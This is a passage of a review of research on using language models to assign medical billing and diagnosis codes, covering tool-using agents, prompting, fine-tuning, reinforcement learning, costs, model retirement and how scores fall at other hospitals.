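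In September 2026, Yock and colleagues compared CodeSeeker with their own agent, which decides for itself what to look up next. They classed codes as rare if they had at most 100 examples in PLM-ICD's training data, uncommon if they had 101 to 1,000, and common if they had more. They then drew 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, 50 for each level, grouping the summaries by their rarest code. Because most summaries contain codes from more than one level, the team computed F1 separately for the 233 rare, 660 uncommon and 1,403 common codes across all 150.

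The team used its separate set of 153 injury notes to test linked codes, such as those for an injury, its cause and where it happened. In the main runs, the agent had eight of its nine tools. The team separately tested the ninth, which supplies suggestions from PLM-ICD.

| System | Rare | Uncommon | Common | Linked, rare | Linked, uncommon | Linked, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.435 |
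| CodeSeeker with Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Opus 4.6 agent, with tools | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.280 |
| Opus 4.6, without tools | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.498 | 0.142 | 0.249 | 0.050 |

On ordinary notes, the fixed routine, CodeSeeker, beat the free agent at every level of code rarity, although both used the same model. Its lead on rare codes was far larger than the sampling uncertainty. CodeSeeker also more than doubled PLM-ICD's score on rare codes and came within 0.05 of it on common ones, but that result depended on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, CodeSeeker scored 0.341 on rare codes and 0.436 on common ones, so a hospital can't assume that a routine will work equally well with a different model.

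CodeSeeker failed almost completely on linked injury codes. It searches the Index for terms that resemble passages in the note, but a note about a broken hip may contain no passage that resembles the code for a fall in a private house. The agent did better because it could search the separate index of external causes and its prompt specified which codes must accompany an injury.

Even so, the agent did not clearly beat PLM-ICD, which looks nothing up. Yock and colleagues write that the agent led on rare and uncommon linked codes, but their table puts PLM-ICD slightly ahead on the uncommon ones. Both differences are well within the margin of error. PLM-ICD was clearly better on common linked codes, probably because it had learned from the same hospital's records which codes the coders there tend to add together.

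The tools improved Opus 4.6 in different ways on the two sets. For rare codes on ordinary notes, precision rose from 0.127 to 0.317 and recall only from 0.322 to 0.399, so looking codes up mainly stopped the model from submitting wrong ones. For common linked codes, the gain came from recall, which rose from 0.028 to 0.241. Without tools, the model hardly ever added codes for a cause or a place.

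Tools did not help in every case. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 0.566 on common codes from memory and 0.546 with the tools, a difference too small to mean much. Current models may be able to give the codes for the most frequent diagnoses without looking them up.

### Where the agent lost codes

Yock and colleagues traced each missed code on the injury notes to the point where the agent lost it. The agent's searches never turned up 66% of the missed injury codes, 83% of the missed codes for the place and 86% of the missed codes for the mechanism, such as a fall or a car crash. Once the agent found the right base code, it almost always completed it correctly. Wrong seventh characters accounted for at most 3% of the misses.

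Wrong codes had a different cause. Across the models, the agent had opened and read between 74% and 95% of them in the Tabular List before submitting them. On the 150 ordinary notes, the searches by Opus 4.6 returned about 67,000 candidates. The agent submitted 2.8% of them, and 56% of those submitted were right.

One published case shows how this happens. A patient with pain in the lower right abdomen was discharged with a diagnosis of colitis versus acute appendicitis. The agent looked up the guideline on uncertain diagnoses, which requires coding both for an inpatient, and got both codes right. It also submitted G47.33 for sleep apnoea, which the note listed under past medical history. The hospital's coders had left that code out because nobody treated the condition during the stay. The Tabular List shows that G47.33 means sleep apnoea, but deciding whether the condition affected this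 admission requires a judgement about the patient's care.

Adding PLM-ICD's suggestions as a ninth tool did not reliably help. GPT-5.2 improved on rare codes because it had been searching too little, but Opus 4.6 got worse. Without the suggestions, Opus 4.6 made about 35 index searches per note and found 59% of the rare codes. It searched 31% less when it had them. With Opus 4.6, the agent took 204 seconds per note, which is slow for a program but much faster than the 22 minutes that coders in Taiwan need.

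A larger study found the same problem at the start of the search. In *Tasks over Application Manuals*, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 code 1,000 MIMIC-IV stays using the 2019 guidelines, Index and Tabular List, which it consulted in four different ways. In 22 of the 25 failed attempts they examined, the model had started from the wrong term or family of codes and then worked consistently within the wrong branch.

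The best of the four methods, which let GPT-5 search several times, had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.37 (an F1 of about 0.45). Some of the low recall may come from the prompt, which told the model to omit a code when in doubt. None of the methods got the complete set of codes right for more than 1% of stays.

That last figure overstates the problem, because the stays had 12.85 codes on average. A coder who got each code right 80% of the time, independently, would complete only about 6% of stays without a mistake. Some of the hospital's own codes are also wrong. The principal diagnosis results are more worrying. The first code on the model's list matched the hospital's principal diagnosis in 50.1% of stays at best, and in 20% with one of the tool-using versions. Since the principal diagnosis largely determines the payment group (DRG), a hospital that billed from these lists would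 often put stays in the wrong group.

### Codes that exist and codes that are right

Checking whether a code exists is easy and removes the most embarrassing errors. In the test by Soroush and colleagues, about 12% of GPT-4's ICD-10-CM answers were invented codes. By September 2026, *LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reported that 99.86% of the ICD-10 codes its system predicted were real.

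One system uses two instances of GPT-5. The first proposes codes with the evidence for each, a program looks the codes up in a database, and the second reviews the list and can send it back, for up to three rounds. On 500 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, F1 averaged 0.41 per note, with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.49. In a typical list of 100 predicted codes, nearly all would be real codes and about 38 would match the hospital's.

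Checking whether a code exists in the database is a lenient test. The database has 192,214 entries, but only about 72,000 codes are billable, so a code can pass the check and still be one that an insurer would reject.

The review rounds did not raise F1 either. On 250 of the notes, a single request to GPT-5 scored 0.411. Adding the reviewer gave 0.398, and adding a set of written lessons from 25 coded notes gave 0.408. The kind of error did change. The single request had the highest precision (0.448), and the reviewed version had the highest recall (0.480). A hospital that wants suggestions for its coders might prefer the reviewed version, although it takes several more requests per note. Larger gains have come from better checks on individual codes and from fine-tuning.

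No model could recover all of the missing score. Ghaffari and colleagues had GPT-5 sort 1,028 disagreements with the hospital's codes on MIMIC-III notes, and it attributed 24.9% to gaps in the documentation, mostly codes with no support in the discharge summary. No professional coder checked this sorting, and a model could understate model error by attributing too many disagreements to the documentation. But the objection that Yock and colleagues raised to MIMIC's gold codes supports the same conclusion.

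Performance was much worse on procedure codes, with an F1 of 0.13 for CPT and the related HCPCS list on the 500 MIMIC-IV notes. These codes depend on billing arrangements that discharge summaries rarely mention, such as whether the doctor or the hospital is charging for a service.

### A task that suits a model as it comes

General models do much better when a search first narrows the codes they can choose from. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 of them on the International Classification of Primary Care, which family doctors in many countries use. The test used 437 short phrases in Brazilian Portuguese that people had typed into a coding search engine. For each phrase, a search by meaning returned the 10 to 200 closest entries from a thesaurus of 73,563 terms, and the model had to choose one code or none.

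Twenty-eight of the 33 models had an F1 above 0.8 without any training on the task. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, reached 0.874. The study appeared in February 2026, but its leading models date from the first half of 2025.

This task is easier than coding a discharge summary for several reasons. The phrase is already isolated, so the model doesn't have to find it in a long text or decide whether the problem it describes affected the patient's care. The model gives only one code, from a classification with about 1,300 categories, and the scoring accepts any of several codes when a phrase is ambiguous. "Chest pain", for example, has four codes in this classification, depending on whether the pain seems to come from the heart, the muscles or the lungs, or has no clear source.

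Most of the score comes from the search engine. Its first result alone scored 0.804, and the best language model added 0.07 to that. GPT-4o without the search results scored 0.427.

These F1 scores are also not comparable with the ones for discharge summaries. The study counts a wrong code as one error, whereas the usual calculation counts two, one for the wrong code and one for the right code that was missed. If a system always gives an answer, an F1 of 0.804 under this rule means that about 67% of its answers are right, and 0.874 means about 78%. That accuracy is useful for a search box in a clinic, where the doctor sees the suggestion and knows what she meant, but it would be poor for submitting codes that nobody has checked.

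The models' main weakness was that they seldom declined to answer. For 16% of the phrases, none of the first ten results was correct, but most models picked one anyway. Of the wrong answers analysed, 49% were cases where the model missed a correct code on the list, and another 35% involved phrases too vague for any code. A larger model was not always worth its price. GPT-4.5 scored about 10% higher than the small GPT-4.1 nano but cost at least a thousand times as much.

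### How old the tested models are

Each score in this field applies to one model at one date, and it is often old by the time it is published. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) collected 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and science. For 12,668 of them, they could compare the paper's best model with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points, and the gap grew by about four points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the later and larger Claude Opus 4.5.

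The size of that gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of testing, and the other dates had to be estimated. Among 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model, the median gap was 3.52 points. Both estimates of the gap cover only the delay before testing. Review and publication add further delay, and readers go on citing the result for years.

The audit also estimates that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the model they had tested. The title *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* has the same problem. Soroush and colleagues queried four families of models over two days in December 2023, with no tools and no clinical notes. The paper names tools and fine-tuning as likely remedies, but a reader who sees only the title in a reference list would not know that.

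The coding studies from 2026 tested more recent models, but they also lagged behind the latest releases. The two September studies that used GPT-5 were testing a model from August 2025. Yock et al. and Cohen et al. used Claude Opus 4.6, and a separate test across five datasets used the later Claude Opus 4.8. By August 2026, *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over health records but not coding, already covered Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

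Newer models may well code better than these scores suggest. GPT-4's score on the recall test rose from 27.5% to 33.9% between its March and November 2023 versions, and CodeSeeker's score on rare codes rose by more than 0.2 when Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-5.2. But Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a paper's findings are not wrong just because it tested a weaker model than the best available. A stronger model could get better at deciding which conditions count, where Opus 4.6 lost most of its score, but it still could not find evidence that the hospital left out of the discharge summary.

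## What does adapting a model to coding add, and what does it cost?

Adaptation helps most when a model codes poorly to begin with. Small models that could barely code from a prompt came close to PLM-ICD after training on thousands of coded records. A strong model gained about as much from a better prompt as a weaker one did from fine-tuning. The work required ranges from rewriting a page of instructions to running four data-centre graphics processors for a week.

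### Rewriting the prompt

Yuan and colleagues tried five prompts on 120 outpatient notes. The shortest told the model that it was a professional coder and specified the output format. The other four added detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning, did both, or had the model pick out the key clinical phrases first. The detailed instructions included coders' MEAT rule, under which a condition counts if the doctor monitored, evaluated, assessed or treated it.

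The table gives F1, averaged per note, for three of the five prompts.

| Model | Shortest prompt | Detailed instructions with reasoning | Key phrases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | 0.398 | 0.556 | 0.423 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.426 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.401 | 0.414 | 0.142 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.416 | 0.272 | 0.407 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 0.353 | 0.340 | 0.342 |
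| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.009 | 0.153 | 0.200 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that elaborate prompts suit stronger models, and the Sonnet results fit that conclusion. But the largest Llama model did not improve with elaborate prompts, while the tiny Mistral model improved considerably, mostly because it had failed almost completely with the short prompt.

The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are four months apart. The later version did better than the earlier one with the short prompt but worse with the detailed prompt, so a hospital that tunes its prompt to one version may lose part of the benefit when the vendor replaces that version.

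### Checking each code against its relatives

Many of the wrong codes lay close to the right one in the classification, so the same team added a checking stage. The whole pipeline has three steps:

1. A model generates codes from the note.
2. A program expands each code into a list of its relatives. These are its siblings and cousins in the Tabular List (codes with the same parent or grandparent) and the codes one or two cross-references away in the Index. The list usually has a few dozen entries.
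3. A second model, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads the note and chooses the best entry from the list.

In one case, the first model assigned M25.561, pain in the right knee, to a patient whose left knee hurt. The second model chose the left-knee code, M25.562, which was on the list because it is a sibling of M25.561.

The second model chose correctly 82.2% of the time when it saw only the descriptions and 77.3% of the time when it saw both codes and descriptions. In both cases, the list included all four kinds of relatives and always contained the right answer.

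| Source of the first codes | F1 before the check | F1 after the check | F1 with a perfect choice from each list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.416 | 0.472 | 0.541 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, fine-tuned | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.673 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June version, best prompt | 0.556 | 0.555 | 0.664 |
| PLM-ICD | 0.248 | 0.294 | 0.319 |

Verification helped models that were weak at coding but barely helped the strong ones. The paper's introduction reports a gain of up to 16 points from verification for Claude 3 Haiku, but according to its table, 15.3 of those points came from fine-tuning.

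The gain for the untuned Haiku is also less useful than it looks, because Sonnet, which checked its work, was the better coder. With the best prompt, the October version of Sonnet scored 0.506 alone, against 0.472 for Haiku and Sonnet together. A hospital already paying for Sonnet would do better to have it code the note directly.

The last column shows how much a better checker could add. Even a perfect checker would leave F1 at about two thirds, because swapping a code for one of its relatives cannot add a diagnosis that the first model missed. The column is only a rough guide, because the real checker scored slightly above the supposed maximum for PLM-ICD with some narrower lists of relatives, which the paper does not explain.

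### Fine-tuning on 67 notes

The fine-tuned Haiku in that table learned from 67 notes. What it had to write during training mattered more than the small size of the dataset would suggest:

| Output during training and testing | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Code, then description | 0.406 | 0.569 |
| Description, then code | 0.304 | 0.520 |
| Description only | 0.103 | 0.110 |
| Code only | 0.327 | 0.000 |

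Writing the description probably helps because it connects the code to words in the note, whereas the characters of a code mean little by themselves. That would explain a smaller gain from training on codes alone, but not a score of zero. A model that put I10 on every list would score above zero, so the output may have been malformed, perhaps in a way that the scoring program could not read. Yuan and colleagues do not give a cause. A hospital that fine-tunes on a few dozen notes should therefore try several output formats.

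The tuned Haiku scored 0.013 higher than the larger Sonnet with its best prompt, which is effectively a tie on 120 test notes. Tuning on 67 expert-coded notes therefore gave about the same accuracy as using a larger model and a longer prompt.

### From imitating coders to earning a reward

*Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* takes adaptation much further, with much smaller models. Its team trained two open models from Alibaba, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, in two main stages on the Boston discharge summaries in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV.

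The first was supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs a summary with the hospital's list of codes, and the model learns to predict that list one token at a time. Training reduces the loss

L = −Σ_t log π(z_t | x, z_<t)

where x is the summary, z_t is the next token of the correct list, z_<t is the part of the list before it, and π is the probability that the model gives to that token. To save memory, the team used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones.

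This loss rewards imitating the text, which is slightly different from coding well. It penalizes a model for giving the right codes in a different order, though order does not affect F1. Writing N17.0 instead of N17.9 is an error in only one token, but it makes the whole code wrong.

The second stage, reinforcement learning, scores complete answers. For each summary the model writes eight lists of codes, and a program computes the F1 of each list against the hospital's codes. A list that the program cannot read gets zero. The method, called GRPO, then compares each score r_j with the others for the same summary:

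A_j = (r_j − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores)

Suppose there are only four lists, with F1 scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the best list gets +1.4, the worst gets −1.4 and the middle two get zero. Training makes the best list more likely and the worst less likely. A cap on each update and a penalty for moving away from a reference model keep the changes small.

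The team then added a refinement it calls progressive hint injection. After each round, it collected the codes the model still missed in each training summary and gave some of them as hints in about half of the next round's prompts. The model had no hints during testing.

The table shows the results for the larger model on the full list of codes.

| Stage | MIMIC-III, micro-F1 | MIMIC-III, macro-F1 | MIMIC-IV, micro-F1 | MIMIC-IV, macro-F1 |
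|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four prompts | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.458 | 0.174 | 0.520 | 0.200 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 0.565 | 0.194 | 0.586 | 0.206 |
| With hints added | 0.566 | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.212 |
| PLM-ICD | 0.597 | 0.283 | 0.596 | 0.237 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning raised F1 by another 0.107 on MIMIC-III and 0.066 on MIMIC-IV. On MIMIC-III, it improved both precision (from 0.550 to 0.628) and recall (from 0.393 to 0.514). The hints hardly changed micro-F1 and raised macro-F1 by about 0.006.

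With only the 50 most frequent codes, supervised fine-tuning left little for reinforcement learning to improve. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.726 to 0.736 on MIMIC-III and from 0.730 to 0.736 on MIMIC-IV. PLM-ICD scored 0.681 and 0.735, so the language model was clearly better on the older ICD-9 codes in MIMIC-III and nearly the same on the ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV.

PLM-ICD still led on the full code list, but its 0.009 lead in micro-F1 on MIMIC-IV is barely larger than the variation between its own training runs. The macro-F1 gap is wider, especially on MIMIC-III. Unlike PLM-ICD, which scores every code on its list, a language model can leave out a rare code.

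A hospital with enough coded records for this kind of training also has enough to train PLM-ICD, which has about a thirtieth of the parameters. If the hospital only needs a list of codes, the larger model costs more without being more accurate.

### Does prompting underestimate language models?

The same study concludes that testing language models with prompts alone "substantially underestimates" what they can do. Its evidence is the increase from 0.030 to 0.587 on MIMIC-IV, but most of that increase is because the prompted models were so small.

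With the plainest prompt, the four-billion-parameter model found 0.3% of the right codes in MIMIC-IV. The team attributes this partly to format, because the scoring program counted only codes placed between two markers and the untrained models often put them elsewhere. In the 50-code test, the prompts also did not list the 50 codes, which the trained models had learned from their examples.

Larger models do far better than small ones with prompting alone. Cohen and colleagues measured 0.419 for Claude Opus 4.6 on Boston summaries, and against that score the advantage of training a small model falls from 0.56 to about 0.17. Even this comparison favours the trained model, because the post-training study excluded codes with fewer than ten training examples.

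So the conclusion holds for frequent codes, where a small trained model beats a much larger prompted one. We can infer little from it about the rarest codes, where Opus 4.6 with access to the code books scored more than twice as high as PLM-ICD. None of these studies trained a model as large as Opus, so we don't know how much training would improve one.

### A small billing model against GPT-5 and Gemini

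*Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification* (Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to daily work, at a hospital in Essen, Germany. The team fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter medical model to assign billing codes to radiology reports. The codes come from the GOÄ, the German fee schedule for privately insured patients, which resembles CPT. The team had 499,601 reports that staff had already coded, and kept a tenth for testing. It trained five versions of the model and accepted a code when at least three agreed on it.

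The model had an F1 of 0.886 on the 50,126 test reports. To compare it with commercial models, the team drew 500 of these reports, excluding any with only a standard text for normal findings, and removed all personal details. The model's F1 on this sample was 0.703.

Both figures are useful to a hospital. The higher one covers the whole workload, including many routine reports, and the lower one covers the reports a biller has to think about. A hospital that budgets for human review based on 0.886 would underestimate the time the difficult reports take.

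The commercial models had memorized almost none of the GOÄ. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.110 on the 500 reports, and most of the others scored close to zero. The team then added the official code definitions and two worked examples to the prompt, which raised GPT-5's score to 0.581. This gain of 0.47 required no training and is larger than any that Yuan and colleagues got from rewording. This approach was possible because this list of codes is short enough to fit in a prompt.

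The team also tested the models on an easier sample of 350 reports, and their ranking reversed. To make this sample, the team dropped 150 reports that depended mostly on the hospital's own rules for surcharges, and deleted from the correct answers 163 surcharge codes that had no basis in the text.

| Model | 500 reports, F1 | 500 reports, all codes right | 350 cleaned reports, F1 | 350 cleaned reports, all codes right |
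|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 4 billion parameters | 0.703 | 35.6% | 0.742 | 46.3% |
| GPT-5 with definitions | 0.581 | 40.0% | 0.895 | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with definitions | 0.582 | 30.0% | 0.893 | 87.7% |
| Kimi K2 with definitions | 0.491 | 43.6% | 0.840 | 81.1% |

Fine-tuning seems to have taught the small model the hospital's surcharge practices, which no outsider could infer from a report. Once the Essen team removed the surcharge codes from the reference answers, the model probably lost points for adding them. The general models were better at coding the contents of the reports. A hospital could therefore put its surcharge rules into ordinary billing software and use a general model for the other codes, though the team did not test that combination.

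Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a much lower F1 than the fine-tuned model on the 500 reports but got more of them completely right (43.6%). It missed many codes (its recall was 0.390), presumably on reports that needed several, and did well on the simple ones. The fine-tuned model is the better choice for suggesting codes to a biller. Its F1 lead would be misleading if bills were sent out without anyone reading them, and even Kimi K2's share of fully correct reports would be far too low for that use.

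### Training without patient records

Hospitals often can't share coded records, and small ones may not have enough. Two studies replaced them with text that contains no patient data.

In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (Cook, Wyatt and colleagues, 2026), the health-records company Veradigm and the data company Snowflake had a language model write the notes. They first reduced real documents to descriptions of their structure and style, leaving out anything about the patient. The model then wrote each note around a randomly chosen code and others likely to occur with it. A search matched each line of the note to possible codes, and a model chose among them to produce the answer key.

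Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these notes raised its F1 from 0.180 to 0.704 for ICD-10-CM and from 0.193 to 0.736 for CPT, but the test notes came from the same process as the training notes. Clinical experts reviewed the labels on 100 synthetic notes about advanced illness, frailty and social circumstances. The model's F1 was 0.44 against the labels they accepted, compared with an average of 0.84 against unreviewed labels in the same three areas. Recall remained high at 0.86, but precision was 0.32, so about two in three of the model's codes were not among the labels the experts accepted.

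The model had evidently learned to reproduce the labelling process, including its excess labels. The experts could only accept or reject labels, so a correct code that the process had missed would also be counted as an error, and the true precision may be somewhat higher. The test included no real patient notes. The model also lost a little general medical knowledge in training, with its average score on nine medical question sets falling from 82.9% to 79.9%.

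In the second study, *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues turned official German code catalogues into 518,116 questions and answers, such as a question about the code for "lung carcinoma of the middle lobe" with the answer C34.2. They trained eight open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested them on 2,024 short tumour descriptions from the university hospital in Mainz. About a tenth of these descriptions also appeared in the catalogue.

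The share of exactly right ICD-10 codes rose from between 1.4% and 24% to between 41% and 58%. The best result is stronger than it looks, because only about 70% of the 100 descriptions that two reviewers checked contained enough information for the full code. "Renal tumour of the right kidney", for instance, has three possible codes, depending on whether the tumour is malignant, benign or uncertain.

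The case against relying on prompts is stronger here because some of the models were fairly large. Putting five examples in the prompt changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +4.3 percentage points, while training added 30 to 40 points. Having three of the models reason before answering did not improve exact accuracy and took more than 100 times as long.

Catalogue training addresses the poor memory for codes that Soroush and colleagues found in GPT-4. A lookup tool also makes up for this and needs no training. Catalogue training can't teach a model which conditions in a long discharge summary should be coded.

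### What training costs

The studies report very different amounts of data and computing. The A40, A100, H100 and H200 are data-centre graphics processors from Nvidia.

| Model | Training examples | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (Yuan and colleagues) | 67 notes, each coded by two experts | Not reported |
| PLM-ICD, retrained for the post-training study | MIMIC summaries and their codes | One A100 |
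| 4 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning | The same | About 24 hours |
| 4 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on the full list | The same | About 160 hours on four H100s |
| 4 billion parameters, billing (Arzideh and colleagues) | About 450,000 radiology reports | The hospital's own hardware; time not reported |
| 7 to 8 billion parameters, tumours (Lenz and colleagues) | 518,116 catalogue questions | 96 to 110 hours on one A40 |
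| 70 billion parameters, tumours (Lenz and colleagues) | The same | 508 hours on two A40s |
| 70 billion parameters, synthetic notes (Cook and colleagues) | Synthetic notes | Eight H200s; time not reported |

Lenz and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model for five passes through the data, but it did best after the first, so about a fifth of the 508 hours of computing would have been enough.

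Expert-coded notes are expensive, but a hospital needs some for testing whichever approach it chooses, so a small fine-tuning set adds only the expense of coding the extra notes. Yuan and colleagues had experts code 207 notes and used 140 of them for development and testing, which left 67 for fine-tuning. If two coders each coded all 67 at the 22 minutes per record that coders in Taiwan needed, they would spend about 50 hours in total, plus the time to settle disagreements. Outpatient notes are usually shorter, so the real figure is probably lower.

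Old billing records cost almost nothing to collect and number in the hundreds of thousands, but they contain mistakes. Arzideh and colleagues warn that their model may reproduce the errors and habits of the staff whose codes it learned from.

A model that runs inside the hospital is better for privacy. The Essen team could train on half a million reports without sending any of them out, but to compare outside models it had to remove personal details from the 500 reports with software and then check them by hand. A model trained on patient records still carries a privacy risk. Cook and colleagues point out that language models memorize parts of their training data, and the Essen team could not publish its model for privacy reasons. Lenz and colleagues could release their model because they had used only public catalogues, so other hospitals can use it without paying to train it again.

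Coding models need updating with each new edition of the code lists. PLM-ICD needs a new output and training examples for every code added after its training, but no hospital has coded notes that use a code on the day it takes effect. Synthetic notes or catalogue questions could fill that gap, though the model would need another training run. An agent with reference tools is easier to update. The one that Yock and colleagues built reads its code books from separate files, so a hospital can replace those files without changing the model, but it would still have to test the agent on the new edition.

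### What renting costs

A hospital that rents a model pays by the token. Yock and colleagues estimate that their agent used about 25,600 tokens per note with Opus 4.6. At that rate, the Taiwanese hospital that Dai and colleagues studied, which writes about 63,000 discharge summaries a year, would use 1.6 billion tokens. That would cost $1,600 a year for every dollar the vendor charges per million tokens. The cost could be about 30 times higher, because Yock and colleagues appear to count the conversation once, but the agent may process it again before each of its 64 tool calls. Coding each note with a single request costs far less.

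Fees are predictable, but the vendor's control over the model is harder to plan for. Arzideh and colleagues list unannounced updates among the risks of commercial models, since an update can change the codes a hospital gets from the same prompt. Choosing a dated version reduces that risk, but only as long as the vendor offers it.

Both models behind the best results in Yuan and colleagues' study have reached Anthropic's retirement dates. In August 2025, Anthropic scheduled the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for retirement on October 29, about eleven weeks later. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3 Haiku as retired on April 20, 2026, 60 days after the announcement. The date can depend on which provider a hospital uses. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* listed the same Haiku model's shutdown date as August 23.

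A hospital that fine-tunes a rented model pays for coded notes and training, then loses the tuned model when the vendor withdraws the base model. It may also be unable to train a replacement. According to a May 2026 email from OpenAI to developers, quoted in the thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* on its developer forum, active customers can start new fine-tuning jobs only until January 6, 2027, and their tuned models will run until OpenAI deprecates the base model.

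A hospital that has only written a prompt loses less when a model is no longer available, but it still has to test the replacement. The old prompt may no longer be the best one, as the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet show. A hospital that runs an open model on its own hardware can decide when to change models, but it has to employ people who can keep the model running.

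## Does a score on one set of records hold for another hospital?

A score on one hospital's records usually does not hold for another hospital. Most of the trained models in the earlier sections learned from one hospital's records and then coded more records from the same hospital. External validation is a harder test, in which a model codes records from an institution that supplied none of its training data. When a Taiwanese team tried this, the F1 of its best model fell from 0.754 to 0.620. Some of that drop is due to worse coding, but some may come from the gold codes, because two coders who read the same note often choose different codes.

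### The same models at two hospitals

Dai and colleagues trained nine models on discharge summaries that a large hospital in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, produced between April 2019 and March 2021. Four choose codes from a fixed list: two older networks (BiGRU and HAN), plain BERT, and PLM-ICD. The other five are language models that write the codes as text. PubMedGPT-2 is small, and the other four have about seven billion parameters each. All nine received only the section of the summary that lists the discharge diagnoses.

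The team then tested the models on two more sets without retraining them. One set has 10,688 summaries from the same hospital in late 2024. The other comes from a hospital in Taitung, in eastern Taiwan, and covers 2021 and 2022. The table gives F1 on all codes.

| Model | Kaohsiung, 2019–2021 | Kaohsiung, late 2024 | Taitung, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | 0.571 | 0.501 | 0.184 |
| HAN | 0.526 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
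| BERT | 0.466 | 0.421 | 0.115 |
| PLM-ICD | 0.678 | 0.678 | 0.573 |
| PubMedGPT-2 | 0.663 | 0.528 | 0.356 |
| Llama 2 | 0.749 | 0.723 | 0.605 |
| MedLlama2 | 0.774 | 0.737 | 0.616 |
| Mistral | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.618 |
| BioMistral | 0.780 | 0.754 | 0.620 |

Every model scored lower in Taitung than in Kaohsiung in 2024. The four larger language models lost between 0.12 and 0.13, while BiGRU and BERT lost most of their score. BERT's precision, the share of the codes it assigned that were right, fell from 0.875 in Kaohsiung, the highest of the nine models, to 0.137 in Taitung, the lowest. Its precision in Taitung was still 0.809 on the 50 most frequent codes, so the large drop was among the less common ones.

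The scores in the 2024 column are slightly too high to be a fair baseline, because Kaohsiung's coders assigned those gold codes during a trial that showed them suggestions from HAN, PubMedGPT-2 or BioMistral. Whenever a coder accepted a suggestion, the gold code matched the model's output. BioMistral's score fell by 0.16 if the 2019–2021 test is used as the baseline instead. The 2024 F1 for PLM-ICD also appears to be wrong, since it is identical to the earlier F1 but the precision and recall printed beside it imply about 0.70.

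HAN lost more than half its score without leaving Kaohsiung, so a few years can do as much damage as a change of hospital.

Removing near-duplicate summaries from BioMistral's training data and adding four more sections of each summary to its input raised its F1 to 0.779 in Kaohsiung and 0.636 in Taitung, but the gap between the two hospitals widened slightly. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the study, reports that the improved model identified the correct main diagnosis for 72.8% of patients in Kaohsiung and 57.3% in Taitung. This measure matters more for payment than F1 does.

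### Why the scores fell

Dai and colleagues found that Taitung's coders used codes that never appeared in the training data. One was Z86.16, for a personal history of COVID-19, which became important only after most of the Kaohsiung records were written. The two hospitals also treat different mixes of illness, and the team suspects that coding practice differs between the regions.

Another proposed cause is where doctors record conditions. Kaohsiung's doctors put most codable conditions in the discharge diagnosis section, while Taitung's spread them through the summary. This especially affects Z-codes, which record reasons for care other than a current illness, such as a chemotherapy session. Taitung uses many Z-codes, and its doctors often imply the reason in the complaint or the care plan without listing it as a diagnosis.

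If that were the main problem, reading the extra sections should have helped most in Taitung, but it added 0.010 there and 0.015 in Kaohsiung. This result gives the explanation little support, though the model may not have learned to use the extra text, because the diagnosis section held nearly everything in its training records. The team also mentions the loss of text beyond the model's input limit, but that cannot explain Taitung's scores, because no summary from Taitung reached the limit.

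Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. The two hospitals also had much in common, including a national template that divides every summary into the same sections. The team thinks this template made the transfer easier. Scores could drop more at a hospital in another country or one with free-form notes.

### Easy patients and hard ones

A model's score can also change with the mix of patients. In *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* (2026), a coding model trained on 500,000 hospital episodes had an F1 of 0.71 across all services. Many of those episodes were kidney dialysis sessions, which are so alike that the hospitals code them automatically. When these sessions were excluded, F1 was 0.579 on the remaining episodes, of which there were roughly 32,000. The difference is about as large as BioMistral's loss between Kaohsiung and Taitung,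 although the model and the health service stayed the same. For a hospital without a dialysis unit, the higher figure would be misleading.

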